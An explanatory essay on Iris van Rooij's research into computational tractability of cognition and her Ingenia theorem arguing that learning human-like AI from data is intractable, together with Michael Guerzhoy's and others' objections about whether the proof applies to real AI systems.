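# Iris van Rooij's argument that learning human-like AI from data is intractable, and her critique of AI hype

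## Van Rooij's research on the limits of computation in the mind

Iris van Rooij is a Dutch cognitive scientist who studies which mental tasks a brain could perform by computation with the time and memory it has. She is professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University in Nijmegen and chairs its Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence, according to *Talk by Prof. Iris van Rooij*, the Interacting Minds Centre's notice for a lecture at Aarhus University. She is also a guest professor at Aarhus. She trained as an experimental psychologist at Radboud, received her doctorate from the University of Victoria in Canada in 2003 with a thesis on tractable cognition, and became a full professor in 2021. In the Voxweb interview *New professor Iris van Rooij asks the critical questions of Artificial Intelligence*, she said that many AI researchers are taken with what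 their models can do, whereas she asks, "What can't they do? Where do they get stuck?" In 2024, after two decades of work on human minds that led to the theorem, she and five co-authors published the Ingenia theorem, which they interpret as proof that no feasible procedure can learn human-like intelligence from data.

That work starts from computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. The term "computation" applies to any physical system that carries out a computational task, including a brain. Van Rooij also uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three questions about a mental capacity: what function it computes (which output goes with which input), what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, computes that function, and how the brain physically realises the algorithm. Most of her research concerns the function. When a psychologist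 proposes one, she asks whether anything could compute it in the time a person takes.

### Sixty beliefs and the classes P and NP

One example she often uses is the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people accept the most coherent set of beliefs. The input is a network of beliefs with constraints between pairs of them. A positive constraint is satisfied if the person accepts both beliefs or rejects both, and a negative constraint is satisfied if the person accepts exactly one. The output is a decision to accept or reject each belief, chosen to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

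With 60 beliefs there are 2^60 assignments, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 36 years to try them all. Each additional belief doubles the time, so ten more multiply it by about a thousand. People can adjust their opinions within minutes of hearing a piece of news.

Computer scientists describe such growth by relating the number of steps to the size of the input, n. A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Trying every assignment takes exponential time, on the order of 2^n. In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, van Rooij (2015) imagined a system that performs 1,000 steps a second. A procedure of 2^n steps would take 12 days at n = 30 and 35,000 years at n = 50. A procedure of n² steps would take 0.9 seconds at n = 30 and 2.5 seconds at n = 50.

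The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, "Does some assignment satisfy at least 100 constraints?" is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed assignment by counting the constraints it satisfies. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P (P ≠ NP), and van Rooij's results all assume this, but nobody has proved it.

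Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems using a reduction, a method that turns a solver for one into a solver for the other. For example, a host might want to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. If each guest is a belief and each feud is a negative constraint, the most coherent assignment gives the best division of the guests. Coherence is therefore at least as hard as the guest problem, which is called Max-Cut. Max-Cut is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it, so coherence is NP-hard too. A polynomial-time algorithm for coherence would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

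Van Rooij's (2018) lecture slides, *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, go too far in stating that NP-hard functions require exponential time or worse. Her 2015 paper uses the safer term "super-polynomial". If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem needs more than polynomial time on infinitely many inputs, but it may be fast on many others. P ≠ NP also doesn't imply that the time must grow like 2^n. A running time of 2^√n outgrows every polynomial too, and at n = 60 it comes to roughly 215 steps. The 36 years is the time needed by exhaustive search, which is only one crude method.

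The same slides list other theories that, like Thagard's, are intractable or that researchers believe are intractable: accounts of analogy, planning, vision, grammar learning, Bayesian belief updating, and the setting of weights in a neural network. Rival schools in cognitive science had long criticized each other's theories as intractable. In 2015, van Rooij argued that any theory general enough to be interesting has this problem, whatever school it comes from.

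### The tractable cognition thesis

If people do something in seconds, the function they compute must be one that a finite system can compute in seconds. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) argued more generally that human cognitive capacities must be computable with realistic resources, so a psychological theory that postulates an intractable capacity needs revision. This constraint is useful because any finite record of behaviour fits many different functions, and the thesis rules out some of them without further experiments.

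Others had advanced the idea before her, usually defining "tractable" as "computable in polynomial time". Van Rooij calls this version the P-Cognition thesis and thinks it is too strict, because it could lead researchers to reject true theories. An NP-hard function may be quick to compute when a particular feature of the input is small, even if the input as a whole is large. Such a feature is called a parameter, k. The function is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm computes it in time g(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and g can be any function of k. Any explosive growth in the running time then depends only on k. Her replacement, the FPT-Cognition thesis, requires only that cognitive functions be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in human life.

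Suppose ten of the 60 beliefs are central, meaning that every constraint in the network involves at least one of them. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to accept or reject those ten. No constraint connects two of the other beliefs, so once the central ten are fixed, an algorithm can settle the rest one at a time, choosing whichever answer satisfies more constraints. Counting one step per belief, a network of n beliefs with k central ones takes 2^k × n steps, which is 61,440 here. The computer that needed 36 years now needs less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and it still finds the exact best answer. With 600 beliefs and the same ten central ones, the number of steps rises only tenfold.

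Van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham teach this method in their textbook *Cognition and Intractability* (2019). The researcher defines a cognitive capacity as a precise function, proves that it is hard to compute, looks for the parameters responsible, and proves that the function becomes tractable when they are small. The revised theory covers only inputs for which those parameters are small. In her slides, van Rooij stresses that researchers still have to check that the parameters are small in real situations, and test in the laboratory whether people's performance breaks down when the parameters are large.

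In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues examined structure-mapping theory, which treats drawing an analogy as finding the best match between two networks of relations. The theory is intractable in general but tractable when the match involves few objects. The Radboud thesis *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* points out that people should therefore find good analogies quickly when there are few objects and do worse as the number grows. The mathematics alone does not show whether such predictions hold. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review chapter on categorisation, language and social reasoning, reports several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version survives. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks people found hard did not match those that are computationally hard.

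Intuition is a poor guide to which revisions make an intractable problem tractable. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, showed this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of either-or clauses can be true. SAT is NP-hard, and on standard assumptions it remains intractable even if the yes-or-no answer only has to be more reliable than a coin flip, as long as the margin over chance does not shrink to almost nothing for long formulas. Limiting each clause to two variables makes SAT tractable with perfect answers, but it does not do the same for the related task of making as many clauses true as possible. Accepting less accurate answers may therefore not make a problem tractable, which also matters for the Ingenia theorem.

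### Heuristics and "as if" explanations

When a theory proves intractable, most cognitive scientists keep it and say that the mind uses heuristics, quick procedures that usually come close to the correct answer. Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, for example, granted that coherence is intractable but pointed to efficient approximation algorithms.

In the paper on heuristics, van Rooij and colleagues reply that this leaves the psychologist with two contradictory theories. By definition, a heuristic gives the wrong output for some inputs. Given one of those inputs, a participant should answer differently depending on whether people compute the most coherent set or run the heuristic, so data that confirm one theory refute the other. The psychologist can restore consistency by saying that people compute whatever function the heuristic computes, but that is a new theory of the capacity.

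A polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem must make infinitely many errors. If there were only finitely many, someone could list the bad inputs in a table with their correct answers, consult the table first and run the heuristic otherwise, and this would solve the problem in polynomial time. The errors may still be rare, or arise only for inputs no human will ever meet, and here the defender of heuristics seems to me to have a fair point. Van Rooij and her co-authors accept it if the defender specifies which inputs matter and shows that the function is tractable on them. The heuristic is then an exact algorithm for a restricted function, which is the kind of revision they recommend anyway.

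They also argue against approximation. If a fast method's answer always differed from the most coherent assignment on at most two of 60 beliefs, one could check all 1,831 assignments within that distance of its answer and keep the best. This would find the most coherent assignment quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. The same goes for any fixed distance. The proof doesn't rule out approximating the number of constraints satisfied, which is easy to do roughly, since flipping a coin for each belief satisfies half the constraints on average. But an assignment can satisfy many constraints and still contain the wrong beliefs, so a psychologist who appeals to approximation has to say which kind they mean.

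Gerd Gigerenzer's proposal that the mind holds a toolbox of many simple heuristics runs into a similar difficulty. Even if one tool always gives the right answer, something must pick out that answer, and a fast way of picking would again yield a fast exact algorithm. A good toolbox must also come from somewhere. In a toy world of ten events and fifty actions from van Rooij's slides, even a toolbox of three short heuristics has about 10^27 possible versions. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that such proposals merely shift the intractable problem to evolution.

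Rational analysis explains behaviour as the best response to an agent's goals and surroundings, but the functions it yields are often intractable. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who work in this field, tried a different way around the problem. They argued that people only behave as if they made the calculations, just as a bird flies without knowing any aerodynamics.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examined what "as if" could mean. If it means that the computation is unconscious, or spread over a neural network with nothing in it that looks like probability theory, the problem remains, because intractability is a property of the function and no algorithm can compute it fast. If it means that evolution worked out the answers in advance, the stored answers could not cover the unbounded supply of new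 cases, since people understand sentences and sort objects that no ancestor ever met. It could also mean that nature gets the result without computing, as soap films supposedly find the shortest network between pegs, but such claims have not held up. Van Rooij and colleagues add that quantum computers could not compute these functions fast either, which is widely believed but does not follow from P ≠ NP. If "as if" just means heuristics or approximation, the earlier objections return.

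People may compute a restricted, tractable function that matches the rational function under normal conditions but differs from it under others, much as birds fly well in ordinary air but fail in a violent enough storm. An observer who saw only normal conditions would think people computed the full rational function.

### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

Thagard's function is computable. A program of a dozen lines could find the most coherent assignment for any network by exhaustive search. But for 100 beliefs, at a billion assignments a second, the search would take about 40 trillion years.

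In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that the AI field now ignores this gap. Computationalism implies that human cognition can in principle be explained or recreated as computation. The field, they write, has taken this to mean that building a machine with such cognition is feasible and will happen soon. They accept the possibility in principle but deny that feasibility follows from it, and take as their motto a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread."

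Van Rooij's earlier work examined the functions that a mind computes from moment to moment. She argued that these must be tractable, since people manage to compute them. Her thesis therefore implies that a program that behaves like a human being could run in reasonable time. The Ingenia theorem instead concerns the engineer's task of finding such a program from examples of human behaviour.

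## The Ingenia theorem and its proof

Van Rooij and colleagues use a thought experiment about Dr. Ingenia, a fictional AI engineer who wants to use machine learning to build an AGI, meaning a system with the breadth of human thought. A chess program deals only with one board, a few kinds of piece and a short, fixed list of rules. A person can play chess, but can also work out why an opponent stormed out of the room and later write about it in a novel. Dr. Ingenia's program has to handle situations as varied as these. Dr. Ingenia can search for this program using a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a human did in it.

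The authors grant computationalism, and so assume that some computation produces the human behaviour in the examples. On that assumption, a program that behaves like a human exists, and they ask whether Dr. Ingenia could find one in a feasible amount of time.

### An engineer with every advantage

Real engineers train their systems mostly on material scraped from the internet and cut off from the circumstances in which people produced it. They often don't know who contributed an item, what situation prompted it, or where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. The authors spare Dr. Ingenia all of this by making five idealisations:

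- (a) Dr. Ingenia can draw examples at random and without bias.
- (b) The examples contain no noise, errors or irrelevant material.
- (c) Dr. Ingenia may use any method at all, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) The method has to succeed only some of the time, and success means a program that does slightly better than chance at behaving like a human.
- (e) Dr. Ingenia has a guarantee that a program good enough to pass this test exists.

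Van Rooij and her co-authors reason that each of these makes the job easier than it is for a real engineer. If even the easy job is infeasible, the real one must be infeasible too. They therefore treat the difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's problem as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data, and they think the real difficulty is far greater.

### AI-by-Learning in symbols

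To prove anything about the task, the authors first have to define it exactly. They call the formal problem AI-by-Learning:

*Given:* an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program L_A, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s is a situation drawn from D.

A situation, s, is a string of n bits, so n measures how complicated situations can be. A behaviour, b, is a string of m bits, and B is the set of all such strings. The paper's examples are a 15-bit situation and a 9-bit behaviour, lengths that allow 32,768 possible situations and 512 possible behaviours. The pairs (s, b) come from a probability distribution, D, which represents what humans do in the situations they meet. B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in situation s, meaning those a human might show there.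 It never includes all of B, so every situation has at least one inappropriate behaviour.

A is the algorithm, L_A is its description in some programming language, and K is the memory available for storing that description. Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and try again with a larger K, but every attempt has some limit. The language can be limited to neural networks or another class of algorithms that Dr. Ingenia favours, as long as it can express at least feedforward networks, logical circuits or simple machines of similar power. Van Rooij and her co-authors think that human cognition calls for a language that can express any computation, but their proof doesn't need this.

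They also allow every algorithm in the class to run in polynomial time, which keeps the theorem compatible with the tractable cognition thesis.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, the probability that a random guess is appropriate, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. Suppose that 8 of the 512 behaviours are appropriate in each situation. A random guess is then right 1.6% of the time. If ε is 0.01, a program passes if it is right 2.6% of the time, so in 97 situations out of 100 it could do something no human would do and still pass. δ(n) is the probability, over the random draw of examples, that the method produces such a program. If δ is 0.05, the method may fail 19 times out of 20.

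Both ε and δ may shrink as situations grow more complicated, but they must be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed number d they stay at or above 1/n^d once n is large enough. A margin of 1/n³ is therefore acceptable, but one of 1/2^n shrinks too fast.

Dr. Ingenia can't just record what people do in every situation, because there are too many possible situations. Recording would work if situations were 15 bits long, since the table would have only 32,768 entries. But a single line of 40 characters takes 320 bits at eight bits per character, and there are about 2 × 10^96 strings of that length, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any feasible method can draw on data from only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest.

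The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no present or future method can solve it in polynomial time. This result depends on an assumption that comes from the problem used in the proof.

### Telling perfect prediction from coin flipping

That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The authors admit that it is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection with human cognition. The input consists of a size limit k and a way to sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

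1. Some efficient program M of size at most k predicts y from x every time, so that Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. Every program M of size at most k, however slow, has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The task is to say which case holds. The δ in case 2 is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the success probability δ(n) above. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the term added to 1/2 is 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. In practice, then, no program of the permitted size does better than a coin flip in case 2.

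In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. The proof settled a question that Ker-I Ko had raised in 1990 about the difficulty of learning efficient programs. Ko had also shown that the result could not be proved by any argument that would still work if every program could consult the same outside source of answers. Most proofs in complexity theory are of this kind, so the question was hard to settle.

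Hirahara got around the obstacle with ideas from encryption. The construction scrambles the labels y using long random functions as keys. A program can predict the labels only if it contains enough of the keys, and a short program can hold only a few. So whether a short program can predict the labels depends on the smallest number of keys that is enough, and finding that number is NP-hard.

Finding some program that fits the data in this construction is easy. In both cases, a simple rule sets the label y according to whether the number of 1s in certain positions of x is odd or even. Given enough examples, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a set of positions that works. But a program that lists those positions may be longer than k, and deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit is hard. The difficulty therefore comes from the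 size limit. K is the corresponding limit in AI-by-Learning.

Hirahara's reduction uses randomness, and so does the procedure that van Rooij and colleagues build on it, so their theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that some problems in NP have no such algorithm. This implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the converse. Most computer scientists believe both statements.

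### Turning a learner into a solver

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a polynomial-time learner for AI-by-Learning exists. It could be a neural network or something nobody has thought of yet, because the argument uses only the learner's inputs and outputs.

The proof takes any input of Perfect-vs-Chance and gives its pairs to the learner, treating each x as a situation and each y as a human's response to it. There are only two behaviours, 0 and 1, and one of them is right for each x, so the chance level is 1/2. The learner's size limit K is set equal to k. In case 1, a perfect program of the permitted size exists, so the learner's guarantee applies. In case 2, any program of that size that the learner returns will be right about half the time.

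To see how this separates the cases, let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. In case 1, then, each run of the learner has at least a 5% chance of returning a program that is right at least 60% of the time. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the learner 100 times, with new samples each time.
2. Test each of the 100 resulting programs on 2,000 fresh pairs and record how often it predicts y correctly.
3. Keep the program with the highest score.
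4. Answer "case 1" if that score is above 55%, and "case 2" otherwise.

In case 1, the probability that all 100 runs fail is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The probability that at least one run produces a good program is therefore at least 0.994.

However, a good program may score badly by chance, and picking the best of 100 favours worthless programs that scored well by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk by bounding the probability that an average over independent samples is far from its true value. For 2,000 samples, the probability that a program's score is off by more than 0.05 in either direction is at most 2e^(−2 × 2,000 × 0.05²) = 2e^(−10), or about 0.00009. The probability that this happens to any of the 100 programs is at most 100 times that, or about 0.009, which is under 1%.

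If every score is within 5 percentage points of the true rate, a program with a true rate of 60% scores at least 55%, and one with a true rate of 50% scores at most 55%. Case 2 allows a true rate slightly above 50%, but the excess makes no practical difference when n is large. In case 1, the two risks add up to about 1.5%. The procedure therefore answers correctly more than 98% of the time in either case, and repeating it and taking the majority answer increases the certainty.

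The procedure must also stay fast as ε and δ shrink. It needs about 5/δ runs and about 20/ε² test samples per run, plus a little extra because more runs give more chances for a misleading score. If ε and δ both equal 1/n, this comes to roughly 100n³ tests in all, or about 100 billion for n = 1,000, but the number grows only polynomially. If δ were 1/2^n, the procedure would need exponentially many runs, which is why the definition rules out negligible values.

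So a polynomial-time learner would give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. Because Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then have such an algorithm too. This contradicts the assumption, so no such learner exists.

The examples in this argument come from Hirahara's construction, not from people. The proof works because it requires the learner to succeed on every samplable distribution, meaning every distribution from which a polynomial-time program can draw examples. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) calls this requirement the proof's central flaw.

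### What the authors infer about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that Dr. Ingenia might succeed for trivially simple situations, where n is small, but they claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity will always take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call claims of inevitable AGI false and misleading because they consider it very unlikely that an AI system made "within the next few decades or so" will resemble a human mind.

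Their argument against inevitability treats building human-like AI as a search through a space of possible programs. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a procedure that provably finds the program, if one exists, in a realistic amount of time. Supporting that claim requires a sound argument that a tractable procedure exists and that the person has it. A trend line or a run of impressive products isn't enough. They say the Ingenia theorem rules out any such procedure, so anyone who calls AGI inevitable on the present path is contradicting a mathematical result.

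Van Rooij and her colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems. Nobody can wait for an intractable procedure to finish, so every system that companies release came from a procedure that was either tractable or stopped early. They conclude that all these systems fail at AI-by-Learning, even though its bar is very low. On their reading, however much a system improves on its predecessors, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and will not match human behaviour even approximately.

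This seems to conflict with the experience of using a chatbot, as van Rooij and her co-authors acknowledge. They reply that people seldom test for human-likeness rigorously, and that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Engineers tend to call a result accurate when it beats the previous best, even though it is accurate only by one measure on one set of data. The co-authors cite research in which systems that had looked human-like differed from people under stricter tests, and other work that traced supposed sudden gains in ability to the researchers' choice of metric. They expect people to keep making claims of human-likeness that are later refuted.

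The authors argue that modelling one capacity at a time, such as language or perception, and joining the parts later would not avoid the problem. Language, reasoning and analogy each have to work in an unlimited range of situations and can draw on anything a person knows, and this breadth is what makes modelling the whole mind hard. A model of language alone would therefore face the same difficulty.

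In their other answer, they grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could make good models of all the parts in polynomial time. If engineers could also join the parts in polynomial time, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. The difficulty would then lie in joining the parts.

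## Whether the theorem applies to real AI systems

Radboud University's September 2024 press release about the theorem calls tech companies' predictions of AGI overblown and unlikely ever to come true. In it, van Rooij says that people in conversation seamlessly use things they learned a year ago or half a lifetime ago. Her co-author Olivia Guest adds that there will "never be enough computing power" for machine learning to match this, because natural resources would run out first.

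On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, mpweiher's post *AGI is far from inevitable* drew 257 comments. Some readers dismissed the paper because its introduction links AI to authoritarian and white supremacist goals. One commenter, who doubted that mathematics could settle the matter yet, said that people who expect AGI soon often accept much weaker arguments than this one. Another cited humans as proof that language can be learned from far less data than chatbots need.

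Participants in the dispute conflated the claims that human-like AI is impossible, that finding it is intractable, and that AGI is not inevitable. The first means that no program could behave like a human, but van Rooij and her co-authors assume that such a program exists. The second means that no method can find the program in polynomial time. The third means that AGI might fail to arrive for any reason, including a war or a ban.

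In her Dutch essay *Denken is meer dan we denken*, van Rooij (2025) carefully distinguishes functions that no algorithm can compute from those that are computable in theory but take too long. She also writes that many people believe today's systems will soon become AGI, or already have, and that she and her colleagues have proved this to be "onzin" (nonsense). This claim is much stronger than "not inevitable", since an event can be likely without being inevitable. The stronger claim is true only if the theorem applies to the systems that companies are actually building.

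### One letter for two distributions

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the theorem doesn't apply to real AI systems. He first published his objection in 2024, and a version appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her co-authors use the letter D for two different things. In their description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of what humans do in the situations they meet. In the proof, D is any samplable distribution, because the learner has to handle whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A learner could do well on human behaviour but fail on those examples, in which case the proof yields no contradiction.

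The proof works if D can be any samplable distribution, but then "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such functions are unlearnable. The name fits if D is human behaviour, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem. The theorem shows that every fast learner fails on some distribution, whereas the claim about AGI is that every fast learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

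Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. The proof does not require D to involve humans, so one could replace "AGI" throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same argument would then make that task intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. A defender might answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow. That reply does not apply to Guerzhoy's other example, which is telling images whose average brightness is above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from darker ones. A learner can do this for images of any size by averaging the pixels and looking for a threshold.

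He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-hard. If each clause has only two variables, a fast algorithm exists, as van Rooij herself has pointed out. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar case in machine learning. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples without error. Engineers still train much larger networks every day, because a worst-case result doesn't make every practical case hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* also makes a point van Rooij would welcome, that the existence of good weights gives no general reason to expect training to find them.

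The objection also undermines van Rooij and her co-authors' claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. They made Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's in five ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that succeeds on every samplable distribution, whereas a real engineer needs to succeed on only one.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he accepts that engineers may never find a learning method suited to it. He concludes that the question remains open.

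### What a repaired proof would need

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, but their work contains some answers. One answer is that the proof does restrict D, by requiring it to be samplable. As Guerzhoy notes, van Rooij stressed this in a post on X. According to computationalism, human behaviour comes from a computation, and if that computation is tractable, the human distribution is samplable. But so are many distributions that have nothing to do with people. For example, a short program can produce ungrammatical strings or illegal chess moves.

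A stronger answer is based on the breadth of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human intelligence as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, and note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that is computable. If so, human behaviour includes the outputs of algorithms that are very hard to learn from examples, such as cryptographic hash functions, which turn any text into a random-looking string.

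Guerzhoy considers this repair and doubts that it works. People have little working memory, so they need paper to carry out a long algorithm. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way, and the task may become pointless if the data leave it out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key used only once, but this is not an interesting limit on AI. It is also unclear whether people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They may only use algorithms close to known ones, which might already appear as computer code in the learner's data.

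Another problem with this repair is that the theorem requires a learner to beat chance only on average over all situations. If people spent 1% of their lives computing hash functions by hand, a learner could fail in all of those situations and still pass easily on the other 99%.

If D is human behaviour, a program that has learned nothing might pass. Suppose that behaviours are replies of 40 characters, or 320 bits. Almost all strings of that length are gibberish, so the chance level is practically zero. A program that always answers "I don't know" beats chance, because a human might give that reply in a fair number of situations. So under the literal definition, it is very hard to defend the claim that every existing system fails at AI-by-Learning. A stricter definition of human-like behaviour could exclude such programs, but Guerzhoy's first demand is that someone supply a definition. Nobody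 can prove a reduction to the human distribution without first describing it mathematically.

He also wants any repaired proof to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, are built to detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, which suits photographs. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well, so a learner can be good at some tasks only by being worse at others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a range of tasks. That counts against promises of a machine that can learn anything, but it doesn't show that human behaviour, which is one highly structured range of tasks, is out of reach.

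The proof as it stands covers every inductive bias, because Dr. Ingenia may use any method, and van Rooij could say so in reply. But if D is fixed as human behaviour, this freedom counts against the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors assume that a program that behaves like a human exists. One permitted method is to ignore the data and print that program, which is quick and always succeeds if K leaves enough room. So a theorem stating that no method can produce human-like behaviour would be false on their own assumptions. Engineers don't know which program to print, but to express that difficulty as a complexity result, one would have to define a family of possible human-like distributions and prove that no single method can learn them all.

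One question van Rooij lists for cognitive science is how a baby can easily learn any human language. Her tractable cognition thesis implies that the baby's brain does this by a tractable computation. At least one tractable learner of human behaviour therefore exists, although a child learns by living among people and not from recorded examples.

When a theory implies that a human capacity is intractable, van Rooij looks for a restriction on the inputs that would make it tractable. Applying her method to AI-by-Learning would mean looking for what makes human behaviour easier to learn than Hirahara's scrambled labels. But she also requires anyone who relies on a restriction to state it and prove that it helps, and nobody has done this for human behaviour as a whole.

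### The objection from evolution

Evolution produced human minds, which is puzzling if no feasible process can produce a human-like one. A commenter on mpweiher's post observed that the human genome has only about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is about 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies arguments for doubting language models by the kind of limit each is based on. Some sceptics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, and others that the computation would take too long. A third group accepts that a suitable program could exist and run fast but denies that a machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data, and the Ingenia theorem is an argument of this third kind.

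Guerzhoy points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable when P ≠ NP, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one we observe only because we could not exist without it. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP if forced to choose.

But a third possibility is that evolution had an easy instance of an NP-hard problem. A process can solve an easy instance quickly, as his own example of two-variable SAT illustrates, and doing so has no bearing on whether P = NP.

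Rich, Blokpoel, de Haan and van Rooij argued in 2020 that psychologists can't escape intractability by attributing the hard part of a computation to evolution. Their argument, which Guerzhoy does not discuss, counts against treating evolution as able to solve any hard problem. But since human minds exist, it shows at most that evolution produced them without solving the general problem.

Evolution also had no target, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce one particular kind of mind. Shuffling a deck of cards produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, but trying to get the same order again by shuffling would be hopeless. Similarly, the existence of human minds is weak evidence that a search for human-like minds would succeed. It is better evidence that a search for general intelligence in a looser sense would succeed, because many different kinds of mind might be as broad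 as ours without resembling it. Even then, an engineer could not infer how long the search would take, because evolution had a planet to work with and took billions of years.

### What "inevitable" requires

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. This is a very demanding standard. In 1990 nobody could have met it for the prediction that a computer would soon beat the world chess champion, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. No polynomial-time procedure can play perfect chess on boards of every size, but Deep Blue only had to beat one player on a standard board.

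If "inevitable" means "provably bound to succeed", the theorem isn't needed to refute the claim, because nobody has such a proof. If it means "very likely unless someone stops it", then trends and past successes are relevant evidence. The theorem could outweigh that evidence only if it applied to human behaviour and had implications for how long the search would take.

The theorem doesn't give actual running times. At n = 1,000, a non-polynomial method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps needs only two, while a polynomial method that takes n^100 steps needs 10^300. So intractability alone doesn't support the forecast that nothing resembling a human mind will appear in the next few decades, or the claim that scaling up to human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time. P ≠ NP doesn't prevent rapid practical progress either. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem*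 described a world in which AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains secure.

Van Rooij's Dutch essay blurs the distinction between intractability and actual running time. Her example is a salesman looking for an affordable route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are more than 10^16 routes, and she writes that no method is guaranteed to work without checking them all. But the Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, finds the shortest route by building it up from the best routes through smaller sets of cities. For 20 cities it needs roughly 400 million steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in less than a second. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to how long a search must take, although the problem is still NP-hard and this algorithm would also be useless with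 100 cities.

### High performance and human-likeness

Tests of real systems can hardly refute the theorem, because it describes what happens as n, the size of a situation, grows without limit. However well a system does, a defender can say that it would fail in more complicated situations. Van Rooij and her co-authors add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which lets them discount almost any good result. Their claim that existing systems don't match human behaviour even approximately is easier to test, because it concerns situations of ordinary size.

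High performance is not evidence of human-likeness, though. In AI-by-Learning, any behaviour that no human would show in a given situation counts as an error, even if it is better than anything a human could do. For example, a chess program that wins with a move no human would play has made an error.

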